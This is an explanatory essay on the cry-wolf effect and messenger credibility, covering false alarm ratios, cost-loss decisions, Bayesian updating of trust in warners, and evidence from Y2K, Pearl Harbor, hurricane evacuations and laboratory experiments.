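# Why accurate warners go unheeded: messenger credibility and the cry-wolf effect

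## What does it mean for an accurate warning to go unheeded?

A warning is a statement that harm is or may be coming, made to people who could do something about it. It goes unheeded when those people do nothing, do too little, or act too late. The usual example is Cassandra, the Trojan princess of Greek myth whom the gods cursed to see the future and never be believed. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" for his own amusement until the villagers stop coming, so nobody comes when a real wolf arrives. Researchers named the "cry-wolf effect" after this fable. It is a fall in people's belief in a warning, or in their response to it, caused by earlier false alarms from the same source.

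Sociologists have studied how the public responds to disaster warnings since about 1960, and historians of intelligence have studied surprise attacks for about as long. The political scientists Meyer, De Franco and Otto asked in their book *Warning about War* why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings while others are "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon". The same question now applies to warnings about artificial intelligence, whose worst predicted harms have not occurred so far.

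### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather services keep the most careful records of their own warnings, and their method also works in other fields. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) present it as a table that sorts cases by whether anyone issued a warning and whether the event happened. Suppose a town's flood office decides each morning whether to warn, and a thousand days turn out as follows (the numbers are invented).

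| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 20 hits | 60 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 5 misses | 915 all clear |

The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms, is 60 / (20 + 60), or 75%. The probability of detection, the share of floods that the office warned of, is 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%.

These warnings are useful despite a false alarm ratio of 75%. Floods came on 25 days in a thousand, so a resident who knew nothing else would put the chance of one at 2.5%. On a day with a warning, the chance is 20 in 80, or 25%, which is ten times as high. On a day without one, it is about half a percent. The ratio is high mainly because floods are rare. The office raised a false alarm on only 6% of the dry days, but there were 975 dry days. Whether a 25% chance justifies moving the furniture upstairs depends on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protective action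 divided by the loss it would prevent.

The office could reduce its false alarms by warning only when the river looks very dangerous. It might then issue 24 warnings and be right with 12 of them, which would lower its false alarm ratio to 50%, but 13 of the 25 floods would come without a warning. Only better forecasting can reduce false alarms without missing more floods. The Birmingham, Alabama, office reported achieving this for tornadoes in the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, with no drop in detection.

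Judging whether a warning was accurate requires a rule for what counts as the event. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area during the warned period. If a tornado flattens a barn just outside that area, the warning still counts as a false alarm, though the farmer may consider it accurate. When Trainor and colleagues asked members of the public to define a false alarm, the answers varied widely. A listener's count of a source's mistakes may therefore differ from the official one, and for warnings about war or technology there is usually no official count.

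### Warnings whose harm has not occurred

The false alarm cell includes both wrong warnings, where the danger never existed, and premature ones, where the danger was real but the date was wrong. The two deserve very different treatment, but until the event happens, an observer can't be sure which kind a warning is, so "unrealised" is a safer word than "false" for a warning with no deadline.

A warning can also be a correct statement of a small probability. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reported that the hurricane forecasts of the time gave any one stretch of coast at most a 10% chance of landfall three days ahead, and 35 to 45% one day ahead. If those figures were right, a town given a 10% chance would escape nine times in ten, and none of those nine forecasts would be an error. The soundness of 10% forecasts can be judged only over a long run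 of them, about a tenth of which should be followed by landfall.

In other cases, people heed a warning and avert the harm. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, though it is less clear-cut than either side claims. To save memory, programmers in earlier decades had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that payrolls, power grids and hospital records could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. American government and business spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and only a few minor faults occurred that night.

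In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The committee found the low level of disruption in other countries "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries that were behind had repaired more in the last two months than anyone noticed, that multinational firms had helped their host countries prepare, and that outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers.

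John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had said before 1 January 2000 that little would happen, drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argued that most of the spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and dealt only with critical systems, yet Italy had as little trouble as the United States. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, as accounting systems began to handle the next year's dates, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives the usual reply that software patches went out worldwide, so those who prepared protected those who did not. Quiggin had already answered that if the patches spread so easily, Australia could have waited for them too.

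The countries that did little are the closest thing to a control group. Their experience is evidence against the more dramatic predictions, though weaker evidence than Quiggin suggests, because some made repairs late and others just set their clocks back. The committee itself conceded that analysts had overestimated chip failures. In late 1998 and early 1999, they had projected that 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the processors inside lifts and medical devices, would fail, but testing at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Repairs probably prevented the predicted failures in some large payment and record systems, while the warning about chips was probably wrong.

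How people remember Y2K matters more for whether they heed later warnings. Quiggin noticed that a quiet New Year could always be credited to the repairs, so nobody who called for repairs risked embarrassment. But when people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they also remove the evidence that would have proved it right. In October 2003 Quiggin sampled 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 of them treated it as an unfounded scare or recalled the boom in equipment spending. According to The Conversation, climate-change deniers and anti-vaccination activists now cite Y2K as proof that experts are not to be trusted. Twenty-five years on, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that the issue would "never be resolved".

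### Where a warning can fail

People often say "nobody listened" after a disaster, but the phrase covers several different failures. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and described response to a warning as a rough sequence. People hear the warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it concerns them, and then decide what to do, checking with neighbours and other sources throughout. This sequence can't start until somebody sends the warning.

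Sometimes officials never issue the warning. Several local governments in Texas ordered evacuations for Hurricane Allen that proved unnecessary, and when Hurricane Alicia approached in 1983, they held back an evacuation warning because they feared being wrong again. The cry-wolf effect, or at least the officials' belief in it, kept the warning from reaching the public. Experts can also express a warning so mildly that it hardly counts as one. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, cites a Reuters investigation which found that British scientists did not forcefully convey their fears about the coronavirus to the government.

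An accurate warning can go unheeded because people never receive it or don't understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings to a population that routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Lindell and Perry (2012) use this case in *The Protective Action Decision Model* to show that people must receive and understand a warning before they can decide whether to believe it. People who receive the same warning may also interpret it differently. One household may hear "flood" and picture a wall of water, while the one next door pictures ankle-deep water.

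An accurate warning can fail because listeners disbelieve it, as Cassandra's did, or because they believe it and still do not act. Householders accept that a storm is coming but assume it will hit somebody else, or they stay to look for a missing pet. According to Meyer, senior officials receive warnings from all sides, usually with a request for money attached, so a minister can agree that a danger is real and still give it low priority. Some experts also do not press for action. In Meyer's account, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse was content to be "heard and understood" and did not seek to have the advice adopted.

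The distinction matters because a warner's reputation mainly affects whether people believe the warning. A more credible warner would not have helped Saragosa. Reputation can still affect the other stages, as it did in Texas, where officials kept silent to protect their reputations.

### Competence and honesty

Credibility is a listener's judgement of whether a source knows the facts and is telling the truth. Lindell and Perry treat expertise and trustworthiness as separate perceptions, though they count accuracy as a mark of trustworthiness, so the two are not completely distinct. Aesop's boy was untrustworthy, whereas a weather forecaster's false alarms raise doubts about expertise. The National Weather Service defends its own false alarms by pointing out that the boy lied to trick the villagers, while its meteorologists base their warnings on data and are sometimes wrong.

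Listeners can discount an honest source's warnings according to its record of errors, and the flood office above shows how much value may remain. A liar's warnings are unrelated to the danger, so they give listeners no information about it. The fable is therefore a poor guide to most real warnings, unless listeners mistake error for deceit, which they often have some reason to do. Meyer writes that officials learn to look for the interest behind a claim to knowledge and tend to see warnings as possible attempts at manipulation. He cites a New York Times investigation suggesting that some early coronavirus warnings in the United States lost force because their recipients thought the people behind them were biased about China. If so, the recipients doubted the warners' motives more than their competence, and a better forecasting record might not have removed that doubt.

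### The warners nobody remembers

Almost everything that people commonly believe about ignored warners comes from cases in which the warner was right. Imagine a ministry that receives 200 warnings of different disasters and dismisses 180 of them. Nine of the 180 come true. Nine inquiries follow, each finds an expert with a memo, and the public concludes that ministries ignore experts at their peril. The other 171 memos stay in the drawer. Dismissal went wrong in 5% of cases, but no inquiry could discover that figure, because nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that did not happen. Had 90 of the 180 warnings come true, each individual story would read exactly the same. (A 5% chance may still justify action if the loss is great enough, but that is an argument about costs, and the stories do not supply it.)

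People also tend to forget warners whom officials heeded, because the harm was averted and there was no disaster to investigate. Famous cases are therefore useful for studying how warnings come to be dismissed, but not for estimating how often dismissal is a mistake.

Hindsight also distorts the cases that do survive. Meyer and his co-authors, who studied conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, found that the literature tends to overestimate how many real warnings were available and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. The classic treatment of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked why Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 surprised a government that had so much information. She distinguished signals, the clues that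 pointed to the attack, from noise, the clues that pointed elsewhere. According to Stanford University Press's summary of the book, some signals were lost among others that suggested a Japanese move southward or into Siberia, some were slowed by bureaucracy, and others were suppressed by secrecy. The pieces lay in different agencies, and no one put them together. Anyone could pick out the signals after the attack, but the day before it they were hard to tell from the noise.

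Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on dangers that are familiar rather than likely. On this reading, Pearl Harbor is hardly a case of an accurate warning going unheeded, since much of the trouble lay in assembling a warning at all. This argument can give leaders too easy an excuse, because they can always say the signals were lost in noise. Meyer advises a healthy scepticism towards leaders who explain why they did not notice.

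If hindsight is the problem, the remedy would be to identify sound warners beforehand. Richard Clarke, a former White House head of counter-terrorism, and R. P. Eddy tried to do this in *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts who had been right but gone unheeded, including Ivor van Heerden, who concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the New Orleans levees were inadequate, and an accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. From these cases they built a "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warner, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. Clarke outlines it in *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette. According to an IBM blog post, it has 24 factors under these headings, each rated high, medium, low or absent. Clarke and Eddy then applied it to dangers that had not yet happened, including those from artificial intelligence, gene editing and asteroid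 impacts.

Parts of the scheme are sensible. MIT News reports that Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. But the list of traits is drawn from warners who were right, so it cannot show that those traits are rarer among warners who were wrong, and plenty of cranks also invite refutation. A reader who commented on Clarke's essay made the related point that anyone could set up a blog for every major city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right in a few of them without deserving a hearing anywhere. The coefficient also combines two separate questions, whether a warner is likely to be right and whether people are likely to ignore them. An event's lack of precedent helps explain why officials dismiss a warning about it, but it is not evidence that the warning is true.

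The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) tried the method on the Madoff warnings, one of the book's own cases, and found that its advice would have given them somewhat low priority. The blogger expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with the scoring, and such disagreement is a problem for a method meant to tell busy officials whom to listen to. In a fair test, several people would independently score a large batch of current warnings and save the scores. Years later, they would check whether the high-scoring warnings had come true more often than the low-scoring ones, counting every warning, including those that proved wrong.

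## How much should a sensible listener discount a warner after false alarms?

Past false alarms should affect whether a listener heeds the next warning, but less directly than people suppose. A source that is wrong three times out of four can still be worth obeying, while another can deserve to lose nearly all its credibility after three errors in a row.

### When a warning is worth obeying

Suppose protective action costs C, an event that catches people unprotected costs L, and the chance of the event is p. Assume too that the action prevents the whole loss. A listener who acts pays C for certain. A listener who does nothing loses L if the event happens, which averages out at p × L. Acting is the cheaper course when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

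p > C / L

where C / L is the cost-loss ratio. When 75% of a source's warnings are false alarms, a warning means a 25% chance of the event, so acting pays whenever protection costs less than a quarter of the loss.

In a thousand days, the invented flood office issued 80 warnings, 20 of them correct, and missed 5 floods. Moving the furniture upstairs costs a resident $100 in time and trouble, and a flood ruins $2,000 worth of furniture left downstairs, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. Without forecasts, the resident would never move the furniture, because the daily chance of a flood is only 2.5%, below that ratio, and the 25 floods would cost $50,000. Obeying every warning costs $18,000, made up of $8,000 for moving furniture and $10,000 for the five missed floods. Obeying the stricter office would cost more, $28,400, because it misses 13 floods, even though only half of its 24 warnings are false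 alarms.

A neighbour with a grand piano might reach the opposite conclusion. If moving costs $600 and the loss is still $2,000, the ratio is 30%. Obeying the first office then costs more than ignoring it, but the neighbour would gain from obeying the stricter one. Both households are being rational, and no single false alarm ratio is too high for everybody.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, make rough estimates of the costs in Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers running about the hills for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. Responding therefore costs 10% of the potential loss, so an honest boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three alarms had been false.

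People can apply the rule reasonably well when they are told the odds. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) let 207 laboratory subjects pay $5 to insure against a $20 loss, which came if they drew a black ball. The insurance breaks even at a 25% chance of loss. The share of subjects who paid rose from 13% when the chance was 10% to 70% when it was 30%. Subjects did worse when they had to interpret an imperfect source. Some sources raised false alarms but never missed a black ball, so an all-clear from one of them meant there was no danger. The false alarms still made subjects trust these all-clears less. After one, 28% paid for protection, compared with 5% after an all-clear from a perfect source.

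### Three false alarms from a siren

In those sums, the source's reliability was known. Listeners usually have to infer it from the record, which they can do with Bayes' theorem by multiplying the odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the new evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a town buys a flood siren that may be informative or useless. An informative siren sounds on 10% of safe days, while a useless one sounds on 50% of all days, safe or not. The townspeople start with odds of 4 to 1 that theirs is informative. A false alarm is five times as likely from a useless siren, so each one divides those odds by five. After three false alarms, the odds have fallen from 4 to 0.8, then 0.16, then 0.032, which leaves about a 3% chance that the siren is informative.

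The value of the next alarm depends on two further assumptions, that floods come on 2.5% of days and that an informative siren sounds on 80% of those days.

| False alarms so far | Chance that the siren is informative | Chance of a flood if it sounds again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 44% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.6% |

The resident for whom moving furniture costs $100, and who acts when the probability is above 5%, should respond to the first alarm and ignore the second. By these numbers, Aesop's villagers, who answered more than one false alarm, were if anything too willing to respond.

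The last column never drops below 2.5%, though. A worthless siren doesn't change the probability of danger, so a listener who treats its alarm as a sign of safety makes a new mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, uses the example of Fidel Castro in old age. If a pundit wrongly announced that Castro was about to die, the right response was to go back to the actuarial table, which still showed a real risk of death for a man his age.

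The table also omits the safe days on which the siren stayed silent. An informative siren is silent on 90% of safe days and a useless one on 50%, so each silent safe day multiplies the odds that the siren is informative by 1.8, and three of them more than undo one false alarm. If the three false alarms came on consecutive days, the siren is probably useless. If they were scattered among 27 silent days, they match the rate expected of an informative siren, and the odds in its favour rise to about 250,000 to 1. That figure isn't credible, because a siren can be bad in other ways. One that sounded at random on 10% of days would produce the same false alarms as a good one, and only its performance on flood days could expose it. People remember alarms much better than silences, so they are likely to judge a source by its alarms and overlook the days when it was rightly silent.

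The useless siren is a fair model of Aesop's boy, who shouted because he was bored, not because he saw a wolf. An honest forecaster who warns too readily is different, because listeners can discount the warnings and still use them. A villager who catches the boy laughing has far stronger evidence against him than one who climbs the hill and finds no wolf, because the laughter suggests that he lied.

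### Ten quiet days after "a 5% chance"

People can't tell from a siren how likely a flood is. Suppose a warner instead announces a 5% chance of a flood on each of ten separate days, and no flood comes. If the warner's figure was correct, the probability of ten dry days was 0.95^10, or about 0.6. A rival who said there was no risk gave that outcome a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6. A listener who began undecided between them should now favour the rival by 63% to 37%, and one who began at 4 to 1 for the warner should still be 71% confident in the warner. It would take about 94 dry days to lower trust in this warner as much as three false alarms lowered trust in the siren.

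Alexander does a similar calculation about the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that each new type of Western weapon might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one, and others declared them refuted each time nothing happened. If the fear amounted to a 2% chance per weapon, three weapons without a catastrophe should lower an undecided listener's belief in it only from 50% to 48.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule of thumb for the same problem in medicine. After n operations without a particular disaster, where n is more than 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon needs about 60 operations without one to rule out a 5% risk with 95% confidence.

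Confident warners should lose credibility much faster than tentative ones. Someone who says "90%" three times implies only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong every time. Alexander concludes that trust should fall slowly after a failed 2% warning and quickly after a failed 98% one.

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the villagers find no wolf, conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong, and are eaten on the third day. A commenter pointed out that the story could fit two kinds of boy. One tells the villagers that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The other shouts "wolf" whenever he privately puts the chance at 5% or more, and people would come to ignore him as they ignore car alarms. Only the first boy has a real grievance, because the second withheld the probability that would have excused his false alarms.

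Some experimental evidence supports stating the probability in a warning. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play a hundred rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cry-wolf effect was stronger among students who received only recommendations than among those who received probabilities. But recommendations alone did better when the best course was to carry on as usual, so probabilities are not always more persuasive.

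Warnings that give a small probability are hard to prove wrong, whether they come from cranks or honest warners. Ten dry days barely distinguish a sound 5% forecast of rain from an invented one, and a person who issues a 5% warning about something new every month can go on for years without being discredited. As with the hurricane forecasts, listeners can judge a long run of warnings together. If two hundred separate 5% warnings produce no events, the warner was almost certainly exaggerating.

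### When the danger is growing

In the cases so far, the risk has been the same each time, but Alexander's main argument concerns risks that increase. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg, then 500 mg, with the same result. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

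An example with invented numbers shows why the doctor's record was no guide. Suppose the doctor believes the fatal dose is between 0 and 2,000 mg, with every value equally likely. The chance that 100 mg kills is 5%. If the patient survives, the chance that 250 mg kills is 150 in 1,900, or 8%. For 500 mg it is 14%, and for 1,000 mg it is 33%, if the patient has survived each earlier dose. The risk rises partly because the steps get bigger, but it would rise slowly even if they were equal. Surviving a dose shows that it wasn't fatal but gives no assurance about the next, larger one.

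Alexander admits he made the patient's mistake about President Biden. Critics had called Biden demented in 2020 and 2022, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander mostly ignored them when they said it again in 2024. But he estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, and two years had passed since the last check. He sees the same error in opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, who argued that safety advocates had worried about smaller models that turned out to be harmless.

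This argument could excuse almost any warner, and Alexander tests it on an invented character, Penny Panic, who predicts at every election that the Republicans will abolish elections if they win. The doctor's excuse doesn't apply to her, because every drug becomes toxic at some dose, but nothing requires a party to overthrow democracy eventually or makes it more likely at each election. Her listeners should start by assuming some fixed chance of it happening per term, and stop trusting her if she keeps claiming a much higher one.

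That distinction is sensible, but it depends mostly on knowing beforehand whether the danger grows. Everyone agrees that it does with drugs. In political disputes, the two sides often disagree about this, and a warner can't settle it by drawing a rising curve. Alexander argues that it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to do serious harm. That supports checking each new system, but people who accept his argument can still disagree about how steeply the danger rises or how far precautions will keep pace.

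A warner who says the danger is growing can still be judged by the probabilities they stated. The doctor with the even spread had given the patient a 75% chance of surviving 500 mg, so the patient's survival adds very little support for a rival who called the drug harmless. A doctor who had said "this will probably kill you" at every dose would be discredited. The first doctor's theory must also set an upper limit on the lethal dose. If the patient takes 2,000 mg and walks home, that theory is refuted too, and the doctor should lose a good deal of credibility for moving the limit to 4,000 mg.

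Listeners need not wait that long, because growing dangers often produce signs before the worst happens. A drug that kills at 1,000 mg may well upset the liver at 500 mg, and a doctor who predicts that sign gives the patient something to check. Normal blood tests at 500 mg would then count against the doctor, even though nobody expected a death at that dose. If a warner offers no probability, limit or early sign, no amount of waiting can show that the warning was wrong. Listeners then have no grounds to trust the warner less for false alarms, but they never had much reason to trust the warner in the first place.

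### When warner and listener face different costs

Some people who worry about AI use the cost-loss rule to defend frequent warnings. They argue that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it for every wolf. They add that if a village disgraces anyone who is wrong once, its lookouts will wait until they are certain before raising the alarm. On this view, people should track each warner's record over many predictions and stop treating every false alarm as a scandal.

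The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the person who owns the sheep is also the one who climbs the hill. Suppose that losing the sheep is a hundred times as bad as making the climb for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours, who would be giving up their evening for someone else's animals. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd should shout and the neighbours should stay at home. If the shepherd keeps shouting at such low odds, the neighbours will stop listening and will stay at home even when the chance is 50%. This objection is strong when the shepherd only raises the alarm, but much weaker when the shepherd also calls out the probability, because each neighbour can then judge whether the climb is worthwhile.

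Warners can also have reasons to hold back. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. The warner alone would be ridiculed for a false alarm, while the harm from a missed disaster would fall on society as a whole. Listeners therefore can't assume that a source with something to lose warns too often, since it may warn too seldom.

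*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models the conflict of interest as a game between an authority and an evacuee. The authority sees an imperfect sign of danger, such as a smoke detector's reading, and decides whether to order people out. The evacuee sees only the order. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the detector gives a strong reading a quarter of the time, when the chance of a fire is 20%, and a weak reading the rest of the time, when the chance is 2%. The authority wants the building empty if the chance of a fire is above 1%. The evacuee, who loses a day's pay by leaving, wants to go only if it is above 10%.

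If the authority gave the order only on strong readings, the evacuee would always obey. But the authority wants people out in either case, so it would then be tempted to give the order on weak readings too. If it gave the order on every weak reading, an order would mean only a 6.5% chance of fire, and the evacuee would stay put. The two sides settle where the authority gives the order on every strong reading and about 42% of weak ones. An order then means a 10% chance of fire, which leaves the evacuee indifferent between obeying and staying. The evacuee obeys just often enough to make an order on a weak reading worth giving.

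The players in this game don't remember false alarms. The evacuee distrusts the order even before the first false alarm, knowing that the authority wants to evacuate even on a weak reading, so an apology or a long quiet spell would not restore trust. Rigos and colleagues recommend better detection. If a weak reading were a reliable enough sign of safety, the authority would no longer want to evacuate on it, and the evacuee could trust every order again. The researchers also advise organisations to announce their drills.

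### Should warners hold back to protect their credibility?

If listeners punish false alarms, a forecaster might do more good by warning less. Roulston and Smith calculated how much less by assuming that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance. Suppose forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and protection costs almost nothing. Under the plain cost-loss rule, the forecaster would then warn at the slightest risk. But with a threshold of t, warnings cover a share 1 − t² of all events, and a share t of people respond. The product, t(1 − t²), is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office at the time used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

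The match is striking but proves little, because Roulston and Smith chose the compliance rule for its simplicity and noted that nobody knew the true one. Even at the best threshold, the public in this example avoids only 38% of the losses that full compliance would prevent. When Roulston and Smith modelled dangerous weather as rare and the public as very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5% of costs. They preferred forecasters to publish their honest probabilities and let users decide.

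Other models give different advice. Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, in *Optimal Credible Warnings*, found that a flood authority with low credibility should warn at lower probabilities. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, modelled an agency that cares about future responses as well as today's. That agency plays down threats when its reputation is poor, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is good, and reports everything it knows only in between. Whether a warner should overstate or understate a threat evidently depends on how listeners form their beliefs, which each team had to assume.

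Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, let trust change over time. In their simulated town, preparedness is half memory of past floods, which fades with a half-life of 25 years, and half trust in the warning system. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. In one run of the simulation, a series of false alarms in the 430s lowered trust. When a severe flood came in year 452, the town suffered more than it would have if false alarms had not affected its preparedness, even though the warning was accurate. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost" of false alarms, and it arose even when protection was free. Trust mattered most in towns with high levees, where floods were too rare to maintain memory of them or to give forecasters many chances to regain trust.

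Sawada and colleagues concede that data do not fully support their rule for trust, and it is a poor standard for a sensible listener. A quiet day with no warning leaves trust unchanged, though such days were the best evidence that the siren worked. A false alarm lowers trust as much as a correct warning raises it, so trust in the flood office, which has three false alarms for every hit, would soon fall to zero, even though the office cut the resident's losses from $50,000 to $18,000. If real townspeople adjust their trust this way, they will stop heeding warnings that are still worth obeying, but whether they do is a question for experiments and field data.

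## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

False alarms can make people slower or less willing to respond, but the effect is usually much milder than in Aesop's fable. In laboratory experiments, students follow a source's advice less when it raises too many false alarms, and in hospitals, nurses take longer to answer alarms when most of them are needless. Some researchers have found a sizeable effect among people who live with hurricane and tornado warnings, while others have found none.

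Researchers can't send extra false tornado warnings to one of two identical towns and then count who takes shelter from a real tornado. They can control the number of false alarms in a laboratory, but only with an invented danger. When they compare real places instead, those with many false alarms also differ from the others in their storms, houses and residents, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the false alarms.

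### Cancelled shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported the first thorough laboratory research on this question in the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz told volunteers they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later made the same threat again. The volunteers were generally less afraid the second time, judging by their heart rates and their own reports. Breznitz called this drop in fear the false alarm effect. However, people who are less afraid may still act on a warning.

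In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 psychology students at the University of Washington manage an imaginary road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Each night, a student saw the forecast low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so by the cost-loss rule it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students also received advice from a computerised aid. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how readily the aid recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms.

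| Aid recommends salt when the chance of freezing is at least | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

The compliance score compares students who saw the advice with students who did not. A score of 1.16 means the students who saw the advice made decisions that matched it 16% more often than they would have without it, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

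Later accounts of this experiment conflict. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quoted LeClerc and Joslyn as reporting a moderate cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and the first controlled evidence of one that they knew of. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) lists the same experiment among research that strongly suggests no such effect. Each description fits a different comparison in the table. When the aid advised action more readily than the cost-loss rule required, and its false alarm ratio was 68% instead of 64%, students followed it less, trusted it less and made costlier decisions. When it advised action slightly less readily than the rule required, and the ratio was 60%, nothing changed significantly. The experiment therefore supports a cry-wolf effect, but it suggests that a small cut in false alarms is unlikely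 to make people more compliant.

The financial effect was also small. Students with the aid that warned most often made decisions that cost an average of $1,056 a night, compared with $1,019 for those whose aid followed the cost-loss rule. Students with no advice did slightly worse than either group, at $1,084, so even an aid that gave too many false alarms seems to have been better than none.

Some of the drop in compliance may have reflected good judgment. The eager aid made 11 more recommendations than the aid that followed the rule, all on nights when the chance of freezing was below 20% and salting was a waste of money. A student who refused those recommendations would score as less compliant while making better decisions. The higher costs show that students didn't reject only the bad advice, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more false alarms from the effect of worse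 advice, because the design changed both at once. Every aid was also wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show what happens when a source's false alarm ratio rises from 10% to 50%.

The strictest aid had the fewest false alarms and the highest trust rating, yet its advice had no effect on what students did. It missed 11 of the 18 freezes, so students had good reason to salt even when its advice was not to. Stated trust in a source is evidently a poor guide to whether people will follow it, which is a problem for the many surveys that measure only trust.

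In another condition, the aid also gave the probability of freezing. With the aid set to the cost-loss rule, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and saved about $59 a night, more than the extra false alarms had cost. But stating the probability doesn't remove the effect. *Weathering Climate Change* reports an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic forecasts to play games for money. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and offered less for a real forecasting service.

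Lost trust can also outlast the errors that caused it. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, some students received inaccurate temperature forecasts and then more accurate ones. They rated their trust in the more accurate forecasts at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among students who received those forecasts first.

### Two hurricanes and an earthquake that never came

When two hurricanes threaten the same coast in one season, they offer a rough natural test of the cry-wolf effect. Dow (1998) described such a case, which she had studied with Susan Cutter. In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran each appeared to be heading for South Carolina and prompted an evacuation of the coast, but both came ashore in North Carolina. If the cry-wolf effect were strong, people who evacuated for Bertha in July should have stayed home for Fran in September.

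Dow and Cutter found little sign of this. Residents seemed to object less to false alarms than to official orders that ignored their circumstances. Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane surveys had also suggested that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. South Carolina later had several more near misses, yet when Hurricane Floyd approached in 1999, people in the south-eastern states evacuated at some of the highest rates ever recorded. Many of them lived inland, beyond the reach of the storm surge.

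Floyd was an enormous storm, so the evacuation may show only that a frightening enough threat overcomes the effect of past false alarms. Hurricane near misses are also less likely than most false alarms to damage trust in forecasters. A family in Myrtle Beach that evacuated for Fran could see wrecked houses up the coast on television. Few viewers would conclude that the forecasters had made up the danger, since the storm was real and had come ashore only a hundred miles or so from where they expected.

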